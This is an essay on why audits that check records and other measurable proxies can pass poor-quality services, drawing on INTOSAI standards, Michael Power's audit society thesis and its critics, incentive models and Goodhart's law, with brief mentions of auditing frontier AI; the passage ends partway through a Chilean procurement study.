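# Audits That Check Measurable Proxies and Miss Quality, in Public Administration and AI

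## What an audit is and how a clean one can miss poor quality

An audit is an independent examination against stated criteria that ends in a conclusion others rely on. A care home can pass one because every resident has a signed care plan on file, even though the staff who signed the plans leave residents unwashed and underfed. This can happen without anyone lying, because the auditor may have read every plan and truthfully reported that none was missing, but never been asked to check whether anyone followed them.

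Governments, companies and charities commission audits because the people who pay for an organisation, or depend on it, usually cannot inspect it themselves. Auditing is most established in company accounts, but health, education and public policy use it too (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025, *Can AI be Auditable?*). Its use on AI systems is recent.

### The parts of an audit

INTOSAI, the international organisation of national audit offices, sets out the parts of every public audit in its *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019). These include at least three parties: the auditor, a responsible party (whoever runs the thing under audit or reports on it) and the intended users, for whom the auditor writes. For the care home, these might be an inspection firm, the company that owns the home, and the council and families who decide where to place people.

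The auditor also needs criteria, the benchmarks to judge against. "Every resident has a care plan that a nurse reviewed in the last six months" is a criterion. "Residents are well looked after" is not much of one yet, since two auditors could read it quite differently. INTOSAI asks auditors to consider whether their criteria are relevant, complete, reliable and objective. These requirements can conflict, as in the care-plan criterion, which is reliable but far from complete.

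Audits also differ in who does the measuring. All financial audits are attestation engagements, in which the responsible party measures itself against the criteria and the auditor checks the result. The auditor therefore inherits that party's choice of what to count. In a direct reporting engagement, the normal form for performance audits, the auditor chooses the subject and criteria and takes the measurements.

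Evidence is any information the auditor uses to decide whether the subject meets the criteria. INTOSAI lists inspection, observation, inquiry, recalculation and reperformance (carrying out a procedure again) among the ways to get it. An auditor can therefore go beyond documents and, for example, sit in the dining room and watch lunch.

The auditor then gives the conclusion with either reasonable or limited assurance. Reasonable assurance is high, and the auditor states that the home complies in all material respects. A matter is "material" if knowing about it would probably change a user's decision. Limited assurance rests on less work, and the auditor states only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the home does not comply. INTOSAI rules out absolute assurance for any audit.

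The International Federation of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 200* defines audit risk as the risk that an auditor gives an inappropriate opinion when a company's accounts contain a material misstatement. An auditor lowers this risk by testing more or testing better. But the definition concerns errors in the accounts, so an auditor could bring audit risk close to zero without learning whether the company's products are any good.

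### What each kind of audit concludes

INTOSAI sorts public audits into three main types. In a financial audit, the auditor concludes whether a care home's accounts are free from material misstatement. In a compliance audit, the auditor concludes whether the home follows the rules, such as employing as many nurses as the law requires or spending a grant on its intended purpose. In a performance audit, the auditor asks whether the home works economically, efficiently and effectively and, if not, why.

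A controls audit checks whether an organisation has procedures and safeguards and whether people follow them. INTOSAI mentions this kind of work only among other engagements, but it is common in business. A controls auditor at the care home might conclude that there is a complaints procedure and that staff log each complaint and answer it within ten days. The auditor could reach that conclusion without assessing whether the answers are any good.

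Standard-setters acknowledge these limits. IFAC states that the opinion on a set of accounts does not assure the organisation's future viability or the efficiency or effectiveness of its management. On controls, IAF and ISO's *IAF ISO Communique Expected Outcomes ISO 9001* states that ISO 9001, a widely used standard for managing quality, sets requirements for an organisation's quality management system, not its products. It adds that a certificate does not imply a superior product.

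The performance audit is the only one of the four kinds whose stated purpose is to assess effectiveness. Commissioning more performance audits would not necessarily solve the problem, because performance auditors, like other auditors, need criteria and evidence, and so have to turn "effective" into something they can check.

### Proxies, and why auditors prefer records

Substantive quality is how well a service or system does what it exists to do for the people it affects. In a care home, it is whether residents are safe, clean, fed, in as little pain as possible and treated with kindness. A proxy is something measurable that the auditor checks in place of that quality, such as care plans on file, hours of staff training or falls per month. Some proxies are much better than others. The number of falls per month tracks safety more closely than training hours do, though a home can also reduce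 falls by keeping residents in bed.

Something is auditable when it leaves evidence that one outsider can check and another can recheck. It can be auditable without being good, or even understood. For AI, Verma and colleagues separate being auditable from being understood, since an outsider with documentation, traceable data and logs can evaluate a system against a standard even if nobody can explain how it reaches its outputs. In the care home, the night log is auditable, but a kind word at three in the morning is also part of the quality of care and leaves no trace.

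Auditors favour records, particularly the audit trail (the records an organisation keeps so that others can check its actions later), partly because records are quick and cheap to check. One person can read many care plans in the time it takes to watch a single resident's day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes outside audits of the companies that build the most capable general AI models. Its higher levels of assurance also tend to take more time and money, because the auditors accept fewer assumptions and verify more claims directly.

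Checking records also produces agreement between auditors. INTOSAI requires the subject of an audit to be "capable of consistent evaluation or measurement against the criteria". Judgements of substance can be much less consistent. *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2016) examined how far doctors agree when they read the notes of patients who died and judge whether the death was preventable. In the British data, 22 trained senior doctors made 653 reviews of 191 deaths. The reliability of a single review was 0.27, where 1 is perfect, and in the American data it was 0.23. So only about a quarter of the variation in scores came from the deaths themselves, and the rest came from differences between reviewers and from noise. Preventability is unusually hard to judge because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Doctors tend to agree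 more when they rate the overall quality of care, but still less than reviewers who work through an explicit checklist.

Auditors must also be able to defend their findings. INTOSAI requires them to document their work so that an experienced auditor with no knowledge of the case could follow the evidence and the reasoning. If the care home's owner appeals, a finding that 40 of the 200 plans were missing will be upheld, but a finding that the place felt neglectful may not be, even if it is true.

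### Four ways a clean audit can mislead

When a service with a clean audit turns out to be bad, several quite different things may have happened, though people say the audit failed.

The auditor may have falsified the audit by signing off on tests nobody ran or evidence nobody saw. The allegations against Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software, are broadly of this kind.

Alternatively, the organisation may have gamed the record, which means improving the measured result without improving the quality it stands for. For example, a manager who hears that auditors count care plans might have the night shift copy out forty identical ones. The auditor would then correctly report forty plans.

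The sample may have been too small. If one file in twenty has a serious defect, an auditor who draws ten files at random has about a 60% chance of seeing no defect at all. With sixty files the chance falls to about 5%, so auditors can fix this problem by checking more files.

If an audit checks the wrong thing, doing it more thoroughly won't help. Here the care plans are real, the staff wrote them in good faith, and the auditor read every one. But having a plan on file has little to do with how staff treat the residents. This is the puzzling way for a clean audit to miss poor quality, because nobody has cheated or done careless work.

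Auditors' own terms partly distinguish having too little evidence from having evidence about the wrong thing. Evidence must be sufficient, which concerns quantity, and appropriate, which concerns relevance and reliability. Whether evidence is appropriate depends on the conclusion it supports. Evidence about care plans is appropriate to a conclusion about care plans, but it becomes misleading when a reader takes it as evidence about care. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a related mistake, the "abstraction error", in which an audit is right about the component it examined and wrong about the company's overall risk. For example, an auditor might establish that an AI company's main product is well controlled but never look at an internal model with wider permissions. According to the paper, this happens because auditors can easily, and often without meaning to, "audit what is most legible rather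 than what is most risk-relevant".

### The expectation gap

Accountants have argued for fifty years, and are still arguing, about the expectation gap, which is the difference between what the public believes an audit covers and what it does cover. Carl Liggio, a lawyer at the accounting firm Arthur Young, wrote about it under that name in 1974. The gap was the central issue in *Fraud and Going Concern in an Audit of Financial Statements*, in which the IAASB, the board that writes the international auditing standards, asked whether its rules on fraud and on a company's survival needed updating.

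*Closing the expectation gap in audit* (2019), from ACCA, a professional body for accountants, reports a survey of 11,000 people in eleven countries. Only 34% picked the correct description of what an auditor does. That figure probably understates what the public knows, because the wrong answers were close to the right one. One wrong answer, for example, was that an auditor "verifies" that accounts have no material mistakes, when the right answer was that an auditor gives an opinion. A clearer sign of misunderstanding is that about 55% agreed that companies would not fail if auditors did their job properly. In Malaysia 75% agreed, though most people in Canada and New Zealand disagreed. Companies fail for many reasons that an auditor of accounts does not currently address, such as an unsustainable business model.

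ACCA divides the gap into three parts. The knowledge gap is the difference between what people think auditors do and what they actually do, the performance gap is between what auditors do and what the standards require, and the evolution gap is between what the standards require and what the public wants. A sound audit of the wrong thing has no performance gap, so any remaining gap is either a misunderstanding or a fair demand for a different audit. ACCA says public ignorance is no excuse for leaving audits as they are, and that seems right. A family choosing a care home wants to know about the care, and a clearer account of what a care-plan audit covers is of little use to them.

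### A worked example

A clean audit can be weak evidence of quality, as an invented example shows. Suppose that of 100 providers of a service, 80 are good and 20 are poor. One auditor checks records and passes 72 of the good providers and 16 of the poor ones. Another uses a direct test, which checks the work or outcome itself, such as an unannounced visit to see how residents are. This auditor also passes 72 good providers, but only 3 poor ones.

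| | Good | Poor | Total | Share that are poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All providers, before any audit | 80 | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Providers that pass the record check | 72 | 16 | 88 | 18% |
| Providers that pass the direct test | 72 | 3 | 75 | 4% |

A provider picked at random has a 20% chance of being poor. Choosing only among those with a clean record check lowers this only to 18%, because the check passes 80% of poor providers as well as 90% of good ones. The value of a pass depends on the ratio between those two rates, so the check can seem useful to someone who sees only that it passes most good providers. Before any audit, the odds that a provider is good are 4 to 1. Passing the record check multiplies these odds by 0.90/0.80, or 1.125, which gives 4.5 to 1. The direct test also passes 90% of good providers but only 15% of poor ones, so a pass multiplies the original odds by 6, which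 gives 24 to 1.

The record check also fails good providers, which make up 8 of the 12 that fail. If the auditor has already read every record, reading more can't reduce the 18% of passing providers that are poor. Gaming would increase that share. If all 20 poor providers learned to produce the right paperwork, they would make up 20 of the 92 that pass, or about 22%, and a provider that passed would be slightly more likely to be poor than one picked at random.

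The example flatters the direct test, of course. It leaves out the price, and it assumes that the tester knows poor care on sight.

### Four views of the problem

People disagree about whether real auditors can get from roughly 18% to roughly 4%, and how. One view, drawn mainly from Michael Power's *The Audit Society*, is that auditing by its nature replaces quality with what organisations can document. Another is that the failure comes from incentives (what people stand to gain or lose from the measured result) and that better design can reduce it. Others, including *Frontier AI Auditing*, favour more independent and better-equipped auditors with access to what organisations do not publish. Some hold that only people who do the work can judge it, so peer review (assessment by trained practitioners of the same work) should take over much of what outside auditors now do.

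Evidence can help answer several questions behind these views. Is there a proxy that still tracks quality once the people being audited know what it is? When auditors check only documents, is that because they cannot examine anything else, because the organisation paying them prefers it, or because documents are the only evidence they could defend? Do practitioners agree enough for outsiders to rely on their judgement, and will they judge colleagues strictly? How often is a direct test practical?

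## The view that auditing replaces quality with what can be documented

Michael Power, who teaches accounting at the London School of Economics, developed this view in *The Audit Explosion* (1994), a pamphlet for the think tank Demos; *Making Things Auditable* (1996), an academic article; and *The Audit Society* (1997), a book that made the idea known well beyond accounting. He wrote about Britain, where audits had spread within a few years from company accounts to hospitals, universities and the environment. According to Power, these audits imposed their own values on the organisations they covered, often causing unintended harm.

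In an article for The Independent on the day the pamphlet came out, Power wrote that Britain needed audits, often very demanding ones, because public bodies and businesses tend towards fraud and waste without strict oversight. But he complained that the country had extended a narrow kind of audit too far and let it crowd out more public, local and face-to-face ways of holding people to account.

### From ruling at a distance to auditing the system

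The argument begins with the reforms that scholars call new public management, in which ministers handed the running of public services to hospitals, schools and agencies but stayed answerable for the money and the results. *‘The Audit Society’ in action* (Cumming, 2014), a doctoral thesis on the health service in Scotland, explains Power's view that audit eased this tension by letting central government supervise services instead of delivering them. Budgets were tight, the public wanted more accountability, and politicians had begun to treat efficiency and quality as problems for managers to solve.

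A ministry can supervise a thousand schools only if each one produces something officials can compare. Officials can't compare good teaching itself, and politicians rarely define it. Day and Klein, whose 1987 work Cumming cites, suggested that politics alone does not produce objectives clear enough for judging effectiveness, so the auditor has to construct measures before starting. A system is much easier to specify than good teaching, since it consists of a policy, a manager in charge of it, a form and a file. Power held that this is how "performance" came to mean the state of an organisation's controls rather than what it achieved.

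Auditors then checked the systems managers used to monitor the work. Power called this "the control of control". Scottish councils, for example, had to provide "Best Value", but Cumming reports that in practice the policy came to focus on processes for showing that councils had considered value when making decisions, rather than on whether residents got it. Such processes look much the same in a council, a factory and a hospital, so an auditor who knows little about the work can audit all three. Power thought this helped audit to spread.

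Organisations changed themselves to suit the audit, which is what Power meant by making things auditable. A university that expects an inspection might appoint a quality officer, redesign its forms and start taking minutes of conversations that used to be informal. When the auditors return, they examine arrangements that exist largely for the audit.

Power also offered an explanation for why weak audits survive. In a 1994 passage quoted in *There is no such thing as audit society* (Maltby, 2007), he thought the expectation gap was useful to both auditors and regulators. Auditors collect fees that match the public's high hopes, and regulators get the appearance of strong assurance. Outsiders seldom learn whether an audit succeeded, so a scandal tends to lead to more auditing. Cumming describes such a case from 2012, after significant gaming of waiting times came to light at NHS Lothian, a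 Scottish health board. The government used the ritual appeal of audit to restore confidence in reported improvements across the health service. But a report by the accounting firm PwC had turned the local matter into a national crisis, so the case does not count only against auditors.

### Decoupling and colonisation

Power's *The Audit Society* describes two opposite ways for an audit to fail. In one, decoupling, the organisation keeps the audit apart from its real work. A separate unit produces the policies and files that auditors ask for, and everyone else carries on as before. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019) gives a fitting example of a diversity officer whose programme consists of half a day's awareness training a year and whose only records are attendance certificates. An auditor could count the certificates and truthfully report that everyone had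 attended, while managers hired and promoted as they always had.

Colonisation means that the audit's values take over the work itself. A common example is the Research Assessment Exercise, a national grading of British university research, held every few years, that affected funding. Times Higher Education's *In checking, we trust*, a review of Power's book, noted that the exercise gave academics an incentive to teach less and write more. A department that responds to this incentive changes its work, and may score well while its students get less attention. The checking also takes time from the work. In an essay for the same publication, Power mentioned that a colleague, the historian Paul Preston, was due to spend the summer of 1996 reading through the exercise's documentation when he could have been doing research.

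Incentives alone could explain much of this. Formal models of misdirected effort predict the same shift from teaching to writing without any theory of auditing. Colonisation is a stronger claim because it implies that people come to see what is measured as the point of the job, and a rise in publications would not establish that.

Power meant both outcomes as ideal types, and Cumming notes that neither is likely to occur in a pure form. Arnaboldi and Lapsley, in a study that Cumming cites, found that researchers have to look for the two together to capture how organisations respond. This makes the thesis hard to refute, because an organisation seems to confirm it whether it ignores its audits or takes them seriously. But an organisation that takes an audit seriously and does its work better as a result would be hard for Power to explain.

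### How keeping records becomes a habit

Neither outcome quite explains why people who dislike audits often keep more records than anyone requires. Power built his 2019 model to explain this. Staff first turn their work into "primary traces", simple, standard records such as a ticked box or a completed questionnaire. The organisation then combines these into an account of its performance, which may be used in a ranking. Each trace leaves out most of what happened, and at first staff know this and resent it.

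Power calls this resistance the "push" and contrasts it with a "pull", the attraction of having one's work in a form that other people accept as fact. Repetition strengthens the pull and weakens the push. The records take up more of the day, criticism becomes tiring and perhaps risky for one's job, and the figures start to look like facts. People who once rejected the exercise begin to ask for better indicators, and later they stop asking and just produce the records.

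In his example, which he describes as stylised but not entirely fictional, a chief executive emails a university researcher to say that her published work helped him make important changes at his company. She is pleased and thinks little more about it. Then her university has to report on the impact of its research outside academia, and her dean presses her to build a case study around the email. She finds the idea crude, since research benefits society in many indirect ways, including through teaching, but she complies. The case study gets the highest score, the dean congratulates her and collects a bonus, and colleagues begin to ask her for advice on impact. Eventually they all look for such emails and edit them for the file without anyone pressing them.

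The story illustrates the pull but isn't evidence for it. For real cases, Power relies heavily on Sauder and Espeland's research on American law schools, where deans criticised and resisted rankings but ended up giving them more attention. This suggests that the mechanism exists outside Britain, but a ranking is not an audit, and the deans could have been responding to applicants and donors.

Power expects record-keeping habits to form faster where people fear blame and where compliance staff have real standing in the organisation. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act set new rules for American companies' internal controls, and the companies and their advisers documented far more than the law required. He also expects less resistance from people who already rate restaurants and track their health at home. Habits should form more slowly where the records have little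 to do with the existing work, and staff there may just tick the boxes.

The model also led Power to grant that auditing can add value. Airline pilots accept the take-off checklist, which also leaves an audit trail, because pilots normally design it and it helps them fly. An ideal such as sustainability has little influence on an organisation until somebody records something about it. Sarbanes-Oxley produced much box-checking, but in time it forced companies to care visibly about internal controls. Even a crude student satisfaction score may give students' experience some weight in a university's decisions. Power concludes that turning a value into records always puts it at risk but does not necessarily subvert it.

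This is a large concession. One could use the conditions Power lists to predict how quickly people will take to keeping records, but not whether the records will help or harm the work, because that depends on what a particular record captures and leaves out.

### Universities, and the reasons experts give

Marilyn Strathern, an anthropologist at Cambridge, made a narrower argument about British universities in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997). She observed that the audit of higher education dealt less with students' education than with what institutions provided for it. Her university had gone through an academic audit in 1992, and national assessors were reviewing teaching one subject area at a time. The assessors gave more weight to how departments taught than to what students learned. Cumming reports that Strathern compared this to an examiner giving candidates marks for bringing their pencils.

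Strathern (2000) wrote in *The Tyranny of Transparency* that the audit exercise appeared to test academics' performance and productivity, but "everyone knows" that it tested how amenable they were to audit. If that is right, a high rating was weak evidence of good teaching. But to show that teaching got worse, we would also need evidence about what students learned.

*Transparency Is Surveillance* (2022), by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, builds on Onora O'Neill's argument in her Reith Lectures that transparency pushes people to conceal their real reasons and invent others for the public. Nguyen argues that it can also limit what they do. Experts often act on reasons that only someone with their training can follow. If they have to justify themselves to outsiders, they come under pressure to do only what they can defend with reasons outsiders will accept. The same can happen in a community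 whose members share an understanding that they cannot easily put into words for others.

Suppose an experienced nurse at the care home thinks a resident is about to fall ill, because something in the woman's manner has changed. The nurse may be right but have nothing to record that an auditor would accept. She can make up a reason, which corrupts the record, or wait for a temperature reading, which delays care. Either way, she hasn't filled in an unnecessary form or tried to improve a score.

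Nguyen accepts that transparency also roots out corruption and bias, so he is pointing out a drawback of transparency, not arguing that experts should be left alone. His argument is weaker when outsiders can judge the result without following the reasoning. Few people could follow an engineer's choice of steel for a bridge, but anyone can see whether the bridge stands. When results are slow or ambiguous, the argument is stronger, and it is one of the better reasons for considering peer review.

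### How well the premises hold

Power's critics have attacked his evidence more than his logic. In *In Search of the Audit Society*, Bowerman, Raby and Humphrey (2000) complained that researchers had gathered very little evidence on what the audit society consisted of. They drew on official and unofficial reports and on interviews with auditors, inspectors and the people they audited in health care, the police and schools. They concluded that audit was only one part of a wider "performance measurement society", alongside inspection and self-assessment. If other parts of that society, such as targets and league tables, cause most of the harm, reforming audits would leave most of it in place. They also found public-sector audit an increasingly questionable function and disputed the claim that it improved services.

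The definition of audit causes a related difficulty. Humphrey and Owen (2000), in *Debating the 'Power' of Audit*, questioned what Power meant by "audit" and "auditability" and how he connected audit with performance measurement. They also thought that auditing could play a more positive role than he generally allowed. Maltby, more bluntly, quotes Power's statement that the significance of audit does not lie in a definition of its role, and replies that his thesis would then have to cover the "health audit" that some Scottish schoolchildren carry out on their snacks. If "audit" covers both counting care plans and visiting unannounced at lunchtime, the faults of the counting can seem to discredit the visits.

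Maltby also disputes Power's history, which treats the company audit as the model that the public sector later copied. English officials were auditing at the Exchequer in the twelfth century. Audit also hasn't always grown out of distrust between strangers. In the cotton-mill companies of mid-nineteenth-century Oldham, shareholders with one vote each relied on fellow shareholders as amateur auditors, and local newspapers published the accounts. The large investors who later bought them out preferred financial controls and inside knowledge. The kind of audit an organisation gets therefore depends partly on who wants the information, which Power's account hardly allows for.

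Audits sometimes give the public what it wants. Maltby mentions a 1997 Ernst & Young audit that revealed lethal dangers to workers making Nike shoes in Vietnam. Companies commission and pay for this kind of audit themselves, and on Power's account it should have produced only comfort. Maltby suspects that much of the audit society literature comes from academics and doctors who resent having to answer to students and patients, and calls it "a stifled chorus of fury at being made accountable". She may be right about some of them, but their resentment would not make their arguments wrong.

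The strongest evidence against an "audit explosion" comes from Hood and colleagues, who studied public-sector management in eight countries. By Maltby's account, they found that the role of audit had not grown dramatically and had even declined. They called the thesis a textbook case of selection on the dependent variable, or choosing cases because they show the effect one wants to explain. Power had left himself somewhat open to this criticism in 2003, when he described the empirical challenge as one of concentrating research on evidence of negative consequences. Research that looks only for harm can't show how often audits help or have no effect.

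Auditors outside Britain also help create the measures they later check, though they do not all push for the same things, so the complaint that this is a British story seems only partly fair. Gendron and colleagues, whom Cumming cites, followed the auditor general's office in Alberta, Canada, from 1979 to 1997. The office changed from a traditional state auditor into a promoter of performance measurement, and it kept recommending performance indicators even when the government rejected that advice. Denmark's national audit office helped develop an accounting system for the armed forces, which left it open to the charge of having become a consultant. New Zealand's audit office also wrote criteria for auditing non-financial performance, but it challenged the Treasury's managerial reforms, and successive auditors-general warned about the erosion of democratic accountability.

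### Power's replies

Power answered some of these points in *The Audit Society: Second Thoughts* (2000), published in the same journal as that year's two critiques. Cumming reports that Power described national audit bodies as especially active in shaping the measurement systems that make audits possible, and gave England's Audit Commission as an example. This weakens the distinction Bowerman and colleagues drew between audit and performance measurement, because one body was promoting both. Power also called for research on how audits affect the people who undergo them, in effect admitting that there was not yet enough.

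Power (2022), in *Afterword Audit Society 2.0?*, asked whether the thesis needs adjusting now that organisations collect so much data digitally and the boundaries between accounting, security and surveillance have blurred. He had already seen in 2019 that these changes could either support or weaken his model. Digital tags extend the audit trail to anything that can be tagged, including fish. But analysts who can relate any piece of data to any other may have less need for the fixed performance accounts on which the model depends.

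Power responds most fully to his critics in *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024). He addresses three weaknesses they had raised: the focus on the United Kingdom, the choice of cases that already showed the effect, and the lack of any mechanism to explain why audits persist. He offers the audit-trail model as an answer and as a basis for new research.

The model supplies a mechanism, but it does much less to address the other two weaknesses. It is a theory illustrated with an invented example from a British university, so it cannot show how common the effect is. Power presents its propositions as testable, but he also finds it difficult to imagine a setting in which the pull would be weak. He adds that a single counterexample would not necessarily undermine the general logic, and a critic could fairly ask how many counterexamples would.

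### Likely, not inevitable

The failure is not inevitable, because auditors can often produce checkable evidence themselves instead of depending on the records an organisation keeps about itself. An inspector can, for example, weigh the food left on residents' plates. Power is right that auditors often rely on the organisation's own systems, which is cheaper. But his reasons for expecting this (cost, portability, fear of blame, and the interests of regulators) explain only why it is common, and a determined client could overcome some of them.

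A smaller limitation does seem unavoidable, because no audit can directly capture the parts of a service that leave no trace. This matters little for a take-off checklist but a good deal for kindness in a care home, though even there an auditor can learn whether residents are clean and fed. Power's argument gives us reason to be strongly suspicious of any favourable audit that relies on the organisation's own paperwork, but no general reason to distrust an auditor who has observed the service directly.

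## The view that the failure comes from incentives and can be reduced by design

Economists explain the failure by what the people under audit stand to gain or lose from the result. In their view, a proxy does harm to the extent that rewarding it draws effort away from what matters. The amount of harm depends on what auditors count and how large the resulting rewards or penalties are, both of which are design choices. If they are right, the failures Power described are faults in particular audits, and better design could reduce them.

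Incentives other than money can change how people spend their day. A care home that passes its audit may keep its contract with the council, and a manager whose home fails may face an unpleasant meeting.

Steven Kerr gave the idea a name in the title of his 1975 paper, *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, and Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, gives later examples from American business. The retailer Sears paid its car mechanics according to the profit on repairs that customers authorised. Mechanics misled customers into authorising repairs they didn't need, and Sears dropped the scheme in 1992, when California officials were preparing to close its repair business in the state. Gibbons also mentions a car windscreen company whose output rose after it switched from salaries to payment per windscreen fitted. That job is narrow and easy to monitor, so the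 number of windscreens fitted misses very little of what matters in the work.

### Tasks that compete for attention

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, analyzed jobs in which the employer can measure only some of the tasks. One of their examples was an American dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing well. Standard models of incentives could not represent the opponents' worry because the worker in those models had only one task.

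In the main version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides attention among several tasks, and the burden on the worker depends only on the total. Giving more attention to one task therefore makes it harder to give attention to the others. They also assume that people like working, up to a point. A teacher on a fixed salary still teaches, and will divide the hours as the school asks because no division pays better than another. Without this assumption, a school that removed a bad incentive would get no work.

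One of their results concerns a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice, and the job is worth nothing to the owner without some of these. If the contract pays anything extra for finishing on time, the builder gains by spending every hour on the measured work. So among contracts that pay a fixed sum plus a rate for the measured result, the best has a rate of zero. This holds even for a builder who doesn't mind risk, whereas economists had usually explained weak incentives by workers' dislike of risk.

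Few jobs are so extreme. For less extreme ones, and leaving risk aside, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward on a measured task reduces to

reward rate = B₁ − B₂ × d

where B₁ is the value of a little more of the measured task, B₂ is the value of a little more of the unmeasured one, and d is how much of the unmeasured task each extra unit of the measured task displaces. Suppose an extra hour of care in the home is worth three times as much as an extra hour of paperwork. Rewarding paperwork then makes sense only if each extra hour of it takes less than twenty minutes away from care. If it takes more, the formula gives a negative rate. Since staff can always do paperwork badly at no cost to themselves, in practice this means no reward.

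Paperwork can also increase care instead of displacing it. If writing a care plan makes a nurse notice what a resident needs, d is negative, and the reward should be higher than the paperwork alone would justify. The pilots' take-off checklist, which Power accepted as useful, may have a similar effect.

Employers can also redesign jobs instead of changing pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that it can be best to give the easily measured tasks to one worker with strong incentives and the other tasks to a second worker with weak incentives. In the care home, an administrator would keep the files and the carers would be left to look after residents. This looks much like decoupling, which Power counted as a way for an audit to fail. It would protect the carers, but auditors would then learn little about the care from the files.

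Some evidence from other researchers fits the theory. Fast-food franchisees, who own their restaurants, paid the parent company at most 10% of sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain the difference by arguing that a manager on commission would neglect the restaurant's long-term value, which is hard to measure and belongs to the company. The pattern doesn't prove this, because people who buy a franchise may differ from people who take a salaried job.

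### Measuring the distortion

Weakening a reward limits the damage but also gives up whatever good the audit might do. The alternative is to find a better measure. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes performance measures by the distortion and the risk they bring. Gibbons presents a simple model of this kind that leaves out risk and is easy to apply to an audit.

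Let a₁ be a care home's effort on paperwork and a₂ its effort on care, and write the pair as a. Quality is f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂, where f₁ and f₂ are the amounts that a unit of each kind of effort adds to quality. The audited measure is g·a = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂, and the home receives a reward of b for each point on that measure. The home's cost of effort is |a|²/2 = (a₁² + a₂²)/2, so each further unit of effort on a task costs more than the last.

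The home chooses the effort a that maximizes b(g·a) − |a|²/2. It adds effort to each task until the reward for a little more equals the added burden, which happens when a = bg. Its effort therefore depends on g and b but not on f.

The value obtained is quality minus the cost of effort. The reward itself drops out, since the home receives what the council pays. Putting a = bg into f·a − |a|²/2 gives

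value = b(f·g) − b²|g|²/2

The council wants the b that makes this largest. Setting the slope, f·g − b|g|², to zero gives

best b = (f·g)/|g|²

and putting that back into the expression for value gives

value at the best b = (f·g)²/(2|g|²)

Suppose that f = (1, 3), so effort on care is worth three times as much as effort on paperwork. The highest value any arrangement could achieve is 5, when the home puts in one unit of paperwork and three of care. An audit of paperwork alone has g = (1, 0). Its best reward rate is 1, the home does one unit of paperwork and no care, and the value is 0.5. An audit that also measures care, with equal weight, has g = (1, 1). Here f·g is 4 and |g|² is 2, so the best rate is 2, the home puts two units into each task, and the value is 16/4, or 4.

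| What the audit measures | g | Best b | Effort on paperwork, care | Value (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork only | (1, 0) | 1 | 1, 0 | 0.5 |
| Both, with equal weight | (1, 1) | 2 | 2, 2 | 4 |
| Care only | (0, 1) | 3 | 0, 3 | 4.5 |
| Both, in their true proportions | (1, 3) | 1 | 1, 3 | 5 |

An audit that checks only care does better than one that gives care and paperwork equal weight, even though paperwork has some value. Adding an item of real but minor value can make an audit worse if it gets the same weight as everything else, which is a risk with long checklists.

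An audit obtains a share of the possible value equal to the squared cosine of the angle between f and g. Doubling every entry in g doesn't change the angle, so an auditor who runs twice as many checks of the same kinds gains nothing, and the best reward rate halves. The angle is about 72 degrees for the paperwork audit and 27 degrees for the audit that weights both tasks equally.

High stakes make a distorted audit worse. At a reward rate of 2, the paperwork audit produces no net gain. At a rate of 3, the home does paperwork worth 3 at a cost of 4.5, and everyone would have been better off without the reward. Gaming can be added to the model as a third kind of effort that raises the score but is worth nothing. If gaming raises the score on the equal-weight audit as easily as honest work does, the best obtainable value falls from 4 to about 2.7.

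The model makes the strong assumptions that somebody knows f and that the home does nothing unless rewarded. It also assumes that the two kinds of effort do not compete, so the paperwork audit fails to encourage care but doesn't displace any. The audit would look worse if they competed in the way Holmstrom and Milgrom describe. The model's reward also rises steadily with the score, whereas many real audits have a pass mark. Gibbons points out that a worker paid for clearing a hurdle has no reason to make an effort after clearing it.

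### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the best-known statement of the problem. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The popular version, which gets its usual wording from Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’*, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Critics of hospital waiting-time targets often cite it.

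One reason this happens is that good files and good care may go together only because well-run homes produce both. Once good files are rewarded, a badly run home can produce them too. Gibbons, drawing on Baker's work, warns that a division's earnings and its company's share price may rise and fall together because the business cycle affects both, yet managers who earn a bonus on this year's earnings may still neglect the long term. Likewise, late paperwork and poor care could be correlated because a flu outbreak among staff causes both, but a bonus for punctual paperwork would not improve residents' care.

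A measure's value depends on the effort it encourages. In the model, Goodhart's law is therefore a tendency that grows stronger as the angle between f and g increases. A measure with g = (1, 3) could become a target without losing any of its value, though real measures that good must be rare.

### Chile: an audit that discouraged auctions

Researchers can't measure f and g directly in a real audit, but they can sometimes see which way the audit changed people's behavior. Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2024), in *Distortion by Audit*, did this for public purchasing in Chile. A school, hospital or ministry there can hold an auction, where it publishes its criteria and any qualified firm can bid. It can also sign a direct contract with a supplier it picks itself, usually after getting a single quote. To do so, it must give one of 21 permitted justifications, such as an emergency. The government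 had been promoting auctions. The national comptroller audited purchases for compliance with the rules, and its officials assumed that audits would, if anything, lead to more auctions.

The comptroller tends to audit large or risky bodies, so a simple comparison of audited and unaudited bodies would mislead. Gerardino and colleagues instead used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a cutoff. In 2011 and 2012 the comptroller gave each medium-risk body an importance score, based mainly on its size, and divided the scores into three bands. Bodies just above a cutoff between bands were 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to be audited than those just below, but otherwise similar. The bodies did not know the score existed, so they could not have tried to fall on one side of a cutoff.

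Just below the cutoff, roughly 65% of spending went through auctions. Just above it, that share was 6.9 to 8.9 percentage points lower. Direct contracts rose by 6.1 to 7.7 points, and more than half of that rise came from contracts justified as emergencies, a justification auditors find hard to check afterwards.

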